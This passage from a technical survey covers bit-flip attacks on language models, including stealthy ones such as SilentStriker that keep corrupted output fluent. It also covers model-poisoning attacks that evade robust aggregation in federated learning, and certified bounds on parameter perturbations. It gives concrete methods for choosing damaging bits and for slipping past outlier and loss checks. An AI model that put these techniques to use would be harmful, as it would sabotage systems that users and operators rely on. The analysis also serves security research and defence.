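Random sign flips do far less damage than chosen ones. Two sign flips chosen using the basic DNL rule disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model that had scored 78% on 50 mathematics problems. With 27 random flips instead, in the same early part of the network, the model still scored 70%. Two other language models kept 80% and 92% accuracy after 100 random flips.

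An attacker who can flip top exponent bits hardly needs a search, because one random flip of such a bit reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 6%. But these flips often change a weight so much that a simple check on the range of the weights would expose them.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows that even random bit flips in INT8 weights occasionally make a model collapse. In 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 pushed its perplexity above 100. In representative failures, a single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. If single bits caused all 26 failures, the model would have roughly 180 such bits among about 680 million.

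Almalky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for this concentration. Language models have a few internal signals, called outlier activations, that are far larger than the rest, and a weight that multiplies one of them has an unusually strong effect. Their method finds the layer that most changes the spread of its signals, then scores each weight there by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the signal it receives. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 40 scores 20, while a weight of 2 that receives a signal of 1 scores 2. The method needs no gradients, and the attacker can run it on a public model with the same architecture as the victim.

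The damage can spread even when few tokens pass through the altered weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. In one test on this model, the flipped exponent bit belonged to an expert that processed 4% of tokens. The answer was nonsense from the first word, although its first several tokens did not pass through that expert. Some prompt tokens had passed through it, and the attention mechanism probably carried their corrupted signals into the answer.

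### Do different searches find the same dangerous bits?

Wang and colleagues compared five search methods on three language models. They flipped 64 bits from each method one at a time, restoring the original INT8 weights after each test. They measured accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions, over ten times as many as Guo and colleagues used.

The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that lowered accuracy by at least 10% of its original value:

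| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL, basic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DNL with one pass | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Almalky and colleagues' method | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Evolutionary search | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |

The evolutionary search did best on two models but found no harmful single flip in Gemma, where only progressive bit search succeeded. Someone who tested Gemma with only the other four methods would have wrongly concluded that no single flip could harm it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the methods were mostly designed to find groups of flips that work together.

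Wang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often contain an existing language model. They flipped the same bits in nine such models without searching again. Each of the 64 flips that the evolutionary search found in Llama-2 removed at least half the accuracy of the vision-language models built on it. For those built on Mistral, 62 or 63 flips did. An attacker could find dangerous bits in a public model and use them to attack other systems that contain a version of it, even if further training has changed the weights.

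### Does zero accuracy mean that the model has lost its abilities?

A score of zero on a four-option test probably means the model has stopped giving valid answers. After the two DNL flips, the Qwen model repeated a sentence offering help with the solution and never solved the problem.

Wang and colleagues measured this by recording whether the model's first token was one of the letters A to D. For 60 of the 64 evolutionary-search flips in Llama-2, at least 90% of first tokens were something else, often a line break or a blank. Exact-match scoring would therefore have given an accuracy of at most 10% for those flips. But for 63 of the 64 flips, they reported accuracies from about 24%, roughly what guessing would give, to about 42%, compared with 47% before. They must have scored accuracy differently, presumably by checking which of the four letters had the highest logit.

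The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. A drop to chance accuracy removes 47% of Llama-2's original accuracy but 61% of Mistral's, because Mistral started higher. With a threshold of 50%, the same collapse looks moderate in Llama-2 and severe in Mistral. The questions about images had no fixed options, so models couldn't keep part of their score by guessing, which may be why the flips looked so much worse in the vision-language models.

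Guo and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. They chose bit flips using MMLU, then tested them on other tasks. Accuracy fell to zero on SST-2 and on school mathematics problems, but on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, it fell only from 79% to 32% for a Llama model and from 83% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. The usual version of ARC-Easy in the software they used compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model doesn't have to format its answer correctly. If they used that version, the Qwen model kept some of its knowledge, since guessing would give about 25%.

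So zero accuracy under exact matching doesn't prove that a flip has erased what the model knew. The damage is just as complete for someone relying on the model's answers, but it is also easy to see. The more extreme cases probably involve both kinds of failure. With 61 of the 64 evolutionary-search flips, Llama-2's perplexity rose from 8 to at least 1,000, so the model became very poor at predicting ordinary text.

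Bit flips can also change a model's output patterns with little loss of accuracy. For at least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2, the model gave one particular answer to more than half the questions, though its accuracy fell by less than 10%.

### SilentStriker: wrong answers in fluent text

SilentStriker, an attack by Xu and colleagues, is meant to avoid such obvious failures by keeping the text fluent. It minimises perplexity plus the square of the total probability that the model gives to the content words of its original answers. The search resembles progressive bit search but flips ten bits per round, and two sample questions were enough to guide it.

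Removing either term shows why the attack needs both. These results are for an INT8 Llama model after 50 flips, with accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

| Terms in the objective | Accuracy | Naturalness, out of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60 |
| Content words only | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Perplexity only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14 |

Before the attack, accuracy was 65.7%, naturalness was 66.0 and perplexity was 19.5. The paper's introduction gives naturalness after the attack as 61.1, but its results section reports that figure for a different attack.

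The naturalness score makes the attack look stealthier than it is. Xu and colleagues told the scoring language model to be very lenient and to ignore facts, logic and coherence. Their instructions give 60 points to "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21." A score of 63 is therefore weak evidence that text is natural. Perplexity had also tripled.

Some of the altered model's sample answers are more obviously wrong than others. It named Thomas Jefferson as the first president of the United States, which a user might accept. When Xu et al. asked it to draft an email inviting colleagues to a meeting, it wrote a general remark about what a team is. Users would quickly notice answers like that, although they might assume the model was unreliable rather than attacked.

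### Why do studies disagree about sign flips?

Some studies find that sign flips barely affect language models, but two were enough to disable Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Guo and colleagues cite an attack by Almalky and others that flipped 500 sign bits in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and left it with 94% accuracy on SST-2. Xu and colleagues found no noticeable effect after flipping the top bit of 500 weights in a 4-bit Llama model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, only one of the 192 flips that basic DNL chose did much harm.

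The number of flips needed probably depends partly on how the attacker chooses the weights. Both attacks with 500 flips used gradients to find sensitive weights. In floating-point formats, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, so it has little effect on a small weight, even one with a large gradient. DNL targets large weights, and SBFA multiplies the gradient by the size of the change. When Xu and colleagues chose the bit that would change each 4-bit weight the most, 40 flips were enough to lower accuracy severely.

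The effect of flipping a weight's sign bit also depends on the number format. DNL is designed for formats where the flip negates the weight, but Wang and colleagues tested DNL on INT8 weights. For the large weights that DNL targets, flipping the INT8 sign bit brings the value close to zero, which is about half the change that negation would make.

The tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time and scored a single token, while the Qwen model had to write long solutions, where an early error can affect every later step.

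Even within one model, the choice of which layers to search can determine whether the attack works. In Qwen3-4B, 30 sign flips that DNL selected from the first five blocks of layers removed only 2% of the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems. When DNL searched all the layers, 14 flips removed all of it.

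## How is it solved when the attacker controls only some participants in training?

An attacker in federated learning can choose only what the malicious clients send, so the server's aggregation rule becomes a constraint on the attack. The problem is to

maximise damage(θ′), subject to θ′ = A(u₁, …, u_c, honest updates)

where u₁ to u_c are the updates from the c malicious clients, A is the aggregation rule and θ′ is the next shared model. There is no explicit budget, because a huge update is as easy to send as a small one. The limit comes from the rule, which may ignore a huge update and leave the attacker with little influence. The attacker also faces a new problem in every round, because the honest updates change as training goes on.

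### Four aggregation rules

Clients can send either changes to the parameters or complete new values. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that the two are equivalent for the rules below. Suppose there are m clients, and the server is configured for at most c malicious ones.

- The mean averages each parameter over all clients.
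- The median takes the middle value of each parameter, or the average of the two middle values if m is even.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum adopts one client's parameters in full. It scores each client by adding up the squared Euclidean distances to the m − c − 2 nearest other clients, and picks the client with the lowest score.

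Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates, such as a mean, can tolerate even one malicious client, and then introduced Krum.

A single parameter is enough to compare the rules. Suppose its current value is 0.5. After local training, four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The attacker controls a fifth client, which would otherwise have sent 1.15. The trimmed mean here discards the lowest and highest values.

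| Fifth client sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| −1000 | −199.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The trimmed mean discards the false value whether it is 0.9 or −1000. But it then keeps the honest 1.0, which it would otherwise have discarded, so the result still falls from 1.15 to 1.10.

In this example, Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest clients, then picks the client with the lowest score. Without an attack, it picks 1.15. If the fifth client sends 0.95, the client that sent 1.0 gains a close neighbour. Its score is 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125, while 1.1 and 1.2 each score 0.02, so Krum picks 1.0. The attack lowers the result further than it does under the trimmed mean, even though Krum rejects the false value.

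Multi-Krum, a common variant of Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

### Pushing against the honest direction

Fang and colleagues replaced the vague aim of damage with something easier to calculate. Let w be the model that the server would have produced without the attack and w′ the model it produces with the attack. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be 1 if the parameter would have risen in this round and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker then tries to

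maximise Σ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ), subject to w′ = A(u₁, …, u_c, honest updates)

In the five-client example, the parameter would have risen from 0.5 to 1.15, so s = 1. Lowering the result to 1.10 contributes 1.15 − 1.10 = 0.05 to the sum.

Like the loss in the budget form, this objective is a proxy for errors, but it is cruder because it weights all parameters equally, even though some affect predictions far more than others. Honest training lowers the loss, so persistently pushing the parameters in the opposite direction should still keep it high. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that rewarded movement in any direction. It worked about as well against Krum, but much worse against the median and the trimmed mean.

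### Reducing the attack on Krum to one number

Krum is hard to optimise against because a tiny change in one update can make it select a different client's update. The attacker would also have to search over every parameter of every malicious update. Fang and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways.

First, the attack uses only malicious updates of the form θ − λs, where θ is the current shared model. This moves every parameter by the same amount, λ, in the opposite direction to the one it would have moved without the attack. With λ = 0.1, the malicious value in the example is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

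Second, they assumed that all the malicious clients send the same update. The distance between these copies is zero, which lowers the Krum score of each. In practice, the attack adds slight random differences to the copies.

The only unknown left is λ, and the attacker wants the largest value at which Krum still picks the malicious update. Fang and colleagues derive an upper bound on λ from the distances between the honest updates. The search starts at this bound and halves λ until Krum picks the malicious update, or stops when λ falls below 0.00001. If the bound is 0.8 and Krum picks the malicious update at 0.1 but not at 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, the attacker uses 0.1. The search doesn't test values between 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker can miss out on almost half of the possible damage.

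Krum can pick an update that moves backwards because honest clients train on different data and disagree slightly about a very large number of parameters. Suppose the honest values of each parameter vary independently around their mean with standard deviation σ. The squared difference between two honest clients then averages 2σ² per parameter, because both contribute noise. A malicious update placed half a standard deviation from the mean has no noise, so its squared difference from an honest client averages only 1.25σ². This makes it closer to the honest clients than they are to each other. The attack on Krum exploits this whenever one round of training moves the parameters only a little compared with the disagreement among clients.

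An attacker who can't see the honest updates has to estimate them. Before the attack, the malicious clients train honestly, and the attacker uses their average to guess the direction in which each parameter changes. The attacker then looks for the largest λ at which Krum would pick the malicious update over these honestly trained models, adding more copies of the malicious update if no λ works.

### Solving the trimmed mean one parameter at a time

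The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, so the attacker can too. If a parameter would have risen without the attack, every malicious client sends a value below the smallest honest one. If it would have fallen, they all send a value above the largest.

This is an exact solution to Fang and colleagues' objective. Lowering a value never raises a trimmed mean, so the attacker should make the malicious values as low as possible. Once they are below all the honest ones, the server discards them and lowering them further has no effect, which is why 0.9 and −1000 gave the same result.

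The attacker still has a reason to prefer 0.9 because it looks less suspicious. Fang and colleagues therefore drew the malicious values from a narrow range. If the smallest honest value is 1.0, the range is 0.5 to 1.0. An attacker who can't see the honest values has the malicious clients train honestly first, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their results, and sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean. The same method works against the median.

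### How much damage did these attacks do?

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks in 2019 on a neural network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They used 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious, and gave the clients different mixtures of digits. The server knew how many clients were malicious and set its rules accordingly. The table gives the share of test images that the final model got wrong:

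| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker sees only malicious clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%. Krum did worst, probably because it adopts one client's parameters in full. If it picks a malicious update, the honest clients have no influence on that round. Under the trimmed mean, honest values still determine the result, and the attacker only affects which of them are averaged.

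Letting the attacker see the honest updates made little difference against Krum, but it raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 14% to 23%. Without them, the attacker had only 20 clients to learn from and probably guessed some directions wrong, and a push in the wrong direction can help training.

Label flipping, a form of data poisoning in which malicious clients train honestly on wrong labels, did much less harm than sending chosen updates. This supports but doesn't prove the conjecture by Avent and colleagues that manipulating updates directly is the stronger attack.

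### A little is enough

Later attacks mostly start from an estimate of the honest mean and add a shift:

malicious update = honest mean + size × direction

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses two of the best-known attacks in this form. The two attacks differ in the direction they use and in how they set the size.

The first comes from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. It shifts every parameter by z times the standard deviation of that parameter across clients. Parameters on which honest clients disagree more can therefore move further without standing out. Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the malicious value becomes the median. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, they reason as follows:

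1. A majority is 26 clients, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie beyond the malicious one.
2. Two clients out of 50 is 4%. On a bell curve, 4% of values lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Every malicious client therefore sends the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations.

This calculation overestimates how large a shift the attacker can reliably use. Only the 26 honest clients can have values beyond the malicious one, and 4% of 26 is about one client. The chance that at least two do is about 28% for any one parameter. A smaller z would be more reliable, and Baruch and colleagues used shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations in their experiments.

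These smaller shifts were still damaging. On the CIFAR-10 images, with about 20% of 51 clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a kind of trimmed mean. These drops must be relative to the original accuracy, because the model scored only 59.6% without an attack. Accuracy under Krum would therefore have fallen to about 20%.

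The plain mean did best, losing 28%. When a fifth of the clients shift by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, because the honest clients dilute the attack. A rule meant to find a typical client can instead return the malicious value. But the server can't simply go back to the mean, because one client sending −1000 would ruin it.

### Reversing the direction of training

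Robust rules usually guarantee that the combined update stays within some distance of the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that this is the wrong guarantee. Training makes progress only if the combined update points in broadly the same direction as the true gradient, meaning their inner product is positive. If the true gradient is short, an update can be close to it and still point the other way.

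In inner-product manipulation, the attacker sends −ε times the mean honest gradient. In the general form above, the direction is minus the mean. A size of 1.1 then gives the mean minus 1.1 times the mean, which is −0.1 times the mean, so ε is 0.1.

The right ε depends on the aggregation rule. Against the median, the malicious values should be large in magnitude. Suppose three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. This could not happen in the earlier five-client example, where every honest client's gradient would have raised the parameter.

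Against Krum, ε should be small, because Krum rejects distant updates. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest gradients range from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. The malicious value gets the lowest score, 0.0244 compared with 0.0304 for the nearest honest client, so Krum selects it. The original tests of Krum included an attack that sent the opposite of the gradient, but they scaled it up to a large size, and Krum resists that version.

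A small ε would do little against a plain mean. With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, ε = 0.1 shrinks the average gradient to about half the size it would have without the attack, but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it requires ε above 14/11, or about 1.27.

The attack becomes easier as training nears its end, because the mean gradient shrinks while the clients' gradients remain spread out. With 13 honest and 12 malicious clients, the attacker can make the median equal the smallest honest value. If the honest values are normally distributed, that value is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below their mean, so the median has the wrong sign on average once the mean gradient falls below that amount.

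### Staying within the honest spread

The min-max and min-sum attacks, which come from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, set the size through an explicit distance constraint. The attacker first fixes a direction, such as the opposite of the mean update, and then looks for the largest size that satisfies one of two conditions:

- Min-max: the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
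- Min-sum: the sum of the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones is no greater than the largest such sum for an honest update.

In the five-client example, the most distant honest values, 1.0 and 1.3, are 0.3 apart. Under min-max, the malicious client cannot send a value below 1.0, because that would be more than 0.3 from the honest value of 1.3. Min-sum gives the same limit. If the malicious client sends 1.0, the trimmed mean is 1.10, the same as when it sends 0.9 or −1000, so the constraint does not weaken the attack here.

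The constraint leaves the attacker more room in a large model. If the honest values vary independently, each condition lets the attacker shift every parameter by about one standard deviation at once. Baruch and colleagues had already shown that a shift of this size does serious damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier attacks did.

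### What a fixed direction leaves out

These attacks choose the size of the update carefully but set its direction by a simple formula. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, object that this direction is not guaranteed to be harmful. Their attack, FMPA, returns to the minimum-change form and solves it through the penalty form, with a hinge on the correct class's probability. It predicts the next shared model from earlier ones, trains the predicted model to make errors while keeping the change small, and then shrinks the update until it is no more unusual than the updates that the attacker's own clients produce by honest training.

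With 20% of clients malicious and the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, FMPA removed 58% of a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy, compared with 53% for min-max and 22% for min-sum. With the median, min-sum removed 57% and FMPA 51%. Optimising the direction helped in most, but not all, of the tests.

An overall distance limit also leaves a gap, which *FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues) exploits by putting all of the extra length into under 0.5% of the parameters. Suppose an honest update has a length of 400 and the attacker lets it grow to 600. Lengths combine by squares, so a tiny group of parameters that contributed almost nothing before can now have a length of √(600² − 400²), or about 447. The attack still worked on one image classifier, ResNet-18, when only 2% of the clients were malicious.

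An attack also moves the model further if it pushes in the same direction every round. Pushes in unrelated directions largely cancel, as random changes to weights do, so 100 rounds of them move the model only about as far as ten rounds in a constant direction. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, attribute the weakness of earlier attacks against defended systems to this cancellation, since those attacks coordinated the malicious clients only within each round.

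### PoiSAFL: hiding among out-of-date updates

Many systems don't wait for slow clients. In semi-asynchronous federated learning, the server regularly combines the updates that have arrived so far. A slow client may therefore send an update based on a shared model from several rounds ago. These stale updates differ from the rest even when the clients are honest, and the server has to tolerate them.

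Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, use that tolerance as the attacker's budget. The attacker can't see the honest clients, but keeps an old model from one of the fastest malicious clients as an example of the stalest update that the server would accept. In each round, the attack tries to

minimise the probability that the next shared model gives correct labels, subject to

- loss of the malicious model ≤ 2.5 × loss of the stale model
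- distance from the malicious model to the shared model ≤ 0.8 × distance from the stale model to the shared model

If the stale model has a loss of 0.8 and is at a distance of 10, the malicious model can have a loss of up to 2.0 and a distance of up to 8. The limit on loss is meant to get past servers that test each model on trusted data, and the limit on distance is meant to get past those that look for outliers. Some servers also reject models whose predictions are too uncertain. To pass that check, the attack trains the malicious models on real data instead of calculating their parameters from a formula.

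Pang and colleagues don't solve this problem exactly. They approximate it in three stages:

1. Starting from the shared model, train a "seed" model to give the correct class as low a probability as possible.
2. For each malicious client, train a model to imitate the seed's outputs while also predicting the true labels. Stop when its loss is within the limit, or after 15 rounds of training.
3. Multiply the model's parameters by a single factor to bring it within the distance limit.

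Multiplying a model by a single factor can't always bring it close enough, because this only moves the model along a straight line through zero. If the third stage fails, the attack returns to the second stage.

The tests used three image collections: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. Each test had 60 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the attack began only in the last 50 rounds of training. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when all clients had similar data. Without an attack, accuracy was about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, 95% on GTSRB and 77% on CIFAR-10.

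| Server's defence | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.8 | 23.8 | 56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 16.8 | 31.5 |
| AFLGuard (compares updates with a trusted one) | 17.6 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| LFR (rejects updates that raise the loss on trusted data) | 47.8 | 11.0 | 30.1 |
| Sageflow (checks loss and uncertainty on trusted data) | 28.2 | 11.0 | 17.2 |
| FLARE (compares the layer before the output) | 22.9 | 16.3 | 21.6 |

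PoiSAFL did more damage than six earlier attacks under every defence except FLARE. Under FLARE, one of the earlier attacks cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 46.5 points, more than twice as much as PoiSAFL did. The distance limit applies to the whole model, so it doesn't control how unusual any single layer looks.

Each stage mattered against the defence it was designed for. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack had almost no effect on LFR or Sageflow without the second stage, and little effect on AFLGuard without the third. An attacker who knew the defence could do more harm by skipping the unnecessary stages. Under Sageflow, this increased the drop in accuracy from 28.2 to 79.4 percentage points, leaving the model about as accurate as random guessing.

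The 20% figure understates the attacker's influence. Honest clients took between one and six time units to train, whereas all 12 of PoiSAFL's malicious clients sent an update every round. If training times were spread evenly, about 20 honest updates would arrive in an average round, making the malicious share about 37%. In the earlier attacks, malicious clients worked at their normal speeds, which Pang and colleagues acknowledge diluted those attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of PoiSAFL's lead comes from better updates and how much from more frequent ones.

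### XFED: attackers who don't communicate

Most of these attacks assume that the malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that assumption. Each malicious client knows only its own data and the shared models the server has sent it. It doesn't know the aggregation rule and never contacts another client.

Each attacker first trains honestly, then adds a shift of size μ in a fixed direction. In the more effective version, the direction is the opposite of the attacker's own locally trained model. The paper's formulas define that model as the full list of parameters, so the attack pulls all the weights towards zero. An attacker with parameters (3, 4), a vector of length 5, would use the direction (−0.6, −0.8).

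This choice is probably why the attackers don't need to communicate. Every client starts the round from the same shared model and moves only a short way from it, so their parameter lists all point in nearly the same direction. The malicious clients therefore push the same way as each other, round after round.

The size μ should be as large as possible without making the update an outlier among honest ones. The attacker can't see the honest updates, so XFED estimates their spread from how much the shared model has changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. Suppose the two parameters have changed as follows:

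| Parameter | Past changes | Median | Median absolute deviation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The size μ is the Euclidean length of the vector of estimates, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the client sends (3, 4) + 0.5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (2.7, 3.6).

The estimate is rough. Combining many updates cancels out much of the difference between them, so the shared model may move less than the honest clients differ from each other, which would make XFED more conservative than necessary. The formula also uses signed changes, so a parameter that has fallen steadily adds less to μ than one that has risen steadily, for no obvious reason.

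Mouri and colleagues tested XFED with 20% of clients malicious on six datasets: four of images, one of customer transactions and one of recordings of human activity. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of them. The second column in each pair gives the largest fall that any of six earlier attacks caused.

| Server's rule or defence | MNIST: XFED | MNIST: best earlier attack | CIFAR-10: XFED | CIFAR-10: best earlier attack |
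|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

On these two datasets, some earlier attack usually did at least as much damage as XFED against the older rules, although Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats earlier attacks by wide margins in almost all cases. The earlier attacks often had more information. Fang and colleagues' attack, for example, had access to every malicious client's update and to the server's rule. XFED's clearest advantage on MNIST was against newer defences such as FLAME, which groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main group.

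FLTrust mostly resisted XFED, which lowered its accuracy by less than nine points in every main test. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server calculates from its own small set of trusted data, but many federated systems exist because the server isn't supposed to hold such data.

XFED also worked when the server sampled only a small share of clients. In a simulation where 500 of 50,000 clients took part in each round, it lowered accuracy on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, by 21 points under the trimmed mean and 68 under FLAME. An attacker would have needed 10,000 malicious clients, and researchers disagree about whether such numbers are realistic. However, Mouri and colleagues report that controlling 5% of clients was enough to defeat FLAME and four other recent defences on MNIST.

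## How large must a parameter change be to alter a prediction?

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest parameter change that alters a prediction. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size can alter it. If an attack succeeds at a size of 0.6 and a certificate covers every change up to 0.2, the smallest change that alters the prediction is larger than 0.2 and at most 0.6. A smaller successful attack or a stronger certificate narrows this range, and if the two bounds meet, they give the exact size.

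### A bound based on the margin

Evans and Tanner derive a certificate from the margin γ and a second number, L, which limits how fast the logits can change with the parameters. A parameter change of ℓ2 size s can move the list of logits by an ℓ2 distance of at most L × s. L is known as a Lipschitz constant. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a change δ makes some wrong class tie with or beat the correct class. The correct class's logit falls by a and the wrong class's logit rises by b. The original gap was at least γ, so a + b must be at least γ.
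2. These two logits move a combined distance of √(a² + b²). For a given distance, a + b is largest when the two movements are equal, and it is then √2 times the distance.
3. The full list of logits moves at least as far as these two, and at most L‖δ‖₂.
4. The label can therefore change only if γ ≤ √2 × L‖δ‖₂, so any change smaller than γ/(√2 × L) leaves the prediction intact.

For a general ℓp size with p ≥ 1, the condition is

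γ ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) × L‖δ‖p

with L measured in the same ℓp size. In the earlier three-class example, the margin is 4 and the final layer receives (3, 4). The bound exactly equals the size of the best attack under all three of these measures:

| Measure | L | 2^((p−1)/p) | Smallest change the bound allows | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
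| ℓ∞ | 7 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

There is no such bound for ℓ0 size, because a single weight could move any distance.

### L must hold for every change the certificate covers

In a deep network, the logits may respond weakly to small parameter changes but strongly to larger ones. Suppose the correct class's logit is fixed at 1 and the wrong class's logit is w₁ × w₂, with both weights at 0.1. The margin is 0.99. The slope with respect to each weight is 0.1 here, so L appears to be 0.14, and the formula then gives a minimum attack size of 4.95. But raising both weights to 1, a change of only 1.27, produces a tie.

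The error comes from measuring L at a single point. Within a distance of 0.77 from the original weights, L is at most 0.91. Using that value in the formula gives a valid certificate of 0.77, which proves that no smaller change can alter the prediction. The true minimum is 1.27.

### The exact formula for one layer

If only one layer's weights can change and the attacker has already chosen the new logits, Evans and Tanner can calculate the smallest ℓ2 change exactly:

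ΔW = (required change in the layer's output) × (the layer's inputs)†

The output here is the signal before any activation function, such as ReLU, is applied. The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix.

The first factor accounts for the later layers. The attacker finds it by working backwards from the new logits to the signals that would produce them. If the later layers double every signal, the altered layer's output has to change only half as much.

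The second factor accounts for the earlier layers, which determine the altered layer's input. For a single input z, the size of ΔW is the length of the required change in output divided by the length of z, so a longer z makes the attack easier. In the three-class example, the required change is (−2, 2, 0), and dividing its length, 2.83, by the length of z, 5, gives 0.566 again.

With several inputs, the attack becomes harder when they resemble each other. In this example, the minimum change rose to 2.02 when the input (4, 3) had to keep its logits. The matrix of the two inputs stretches a vector by a factor of 7 in the direction they share but by a factor of only 1 in the direction where they differ. The attacker has to use the second direction to alter one prediction without affecting the other. If there are too many inputs to satisfy every requirement, the formula gives the least-squares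 fit, and the attack may fail.

The formula also shows that altering a few predictions requires only a low-rank ΔW. If the logits change for a single input, every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, so ΔW has rank one. Altering the logits for s inputs requires a ΔW of rank at most s.

### When the formula applies

Working backwards from the logits requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that nearby logits can be traced back to signals at the altered layer. Leaky ReLU allows this because it shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Ordinary ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the original value can't be recovered. The formula still works with ordinary ReLU if all the signals involved stay positive and the later weight matrices are invertible.

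Pooling layers, which replace several values with their maximum or average, also discard information. Evans and Tanner handle them by choosing one set of signals that would give the required result. This produces a successful change, but not always the smallest one. The change may also not be the smallest when a hidden layer has more units than there are classes, since many different signals can then lead to the same logits.

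The five-layer network in Evans and Tanner's penalty-form experiment used leaky ReLU units. To make the runner-up class win, the formula gave changes of 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105 for layers one to five. The first layer therefore needed a change about four times as large as either of the last two. Every trained change that altered the prediction was at least as large as the formula's.

Even so, these five sizes do not guarantee that every smaller change will leave the label the same. They assume that the top two logits move by equal amounts and the others stay fixed. This requires the smallest parameter change in the final layer, but a different set of wrong logits might require a smaller change in an earlier layer.

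### Changes to several layers

The formula does not extend to several layers, because the unknown weight changes in different layers multiply each other. However, Evans and Tanner prove that letting the attacker change more layers can never increase the minimum, because the attacker could leave the extra layers unchanged.

Their experiment used a ten-layer network with no activation functions and 32 units in each hidden layer. After training it, they changed one training point's label and retrained the network with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The weights changed less overall when more layers were free to change. When only one layer could change, the first layer needed the largest change and the second needed far less. The size then rose gradually through the later layers before falling at the last. The single-layer margin bound followed the same trend and never exceeded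 the changes that training found.

### Estimates for larger networks

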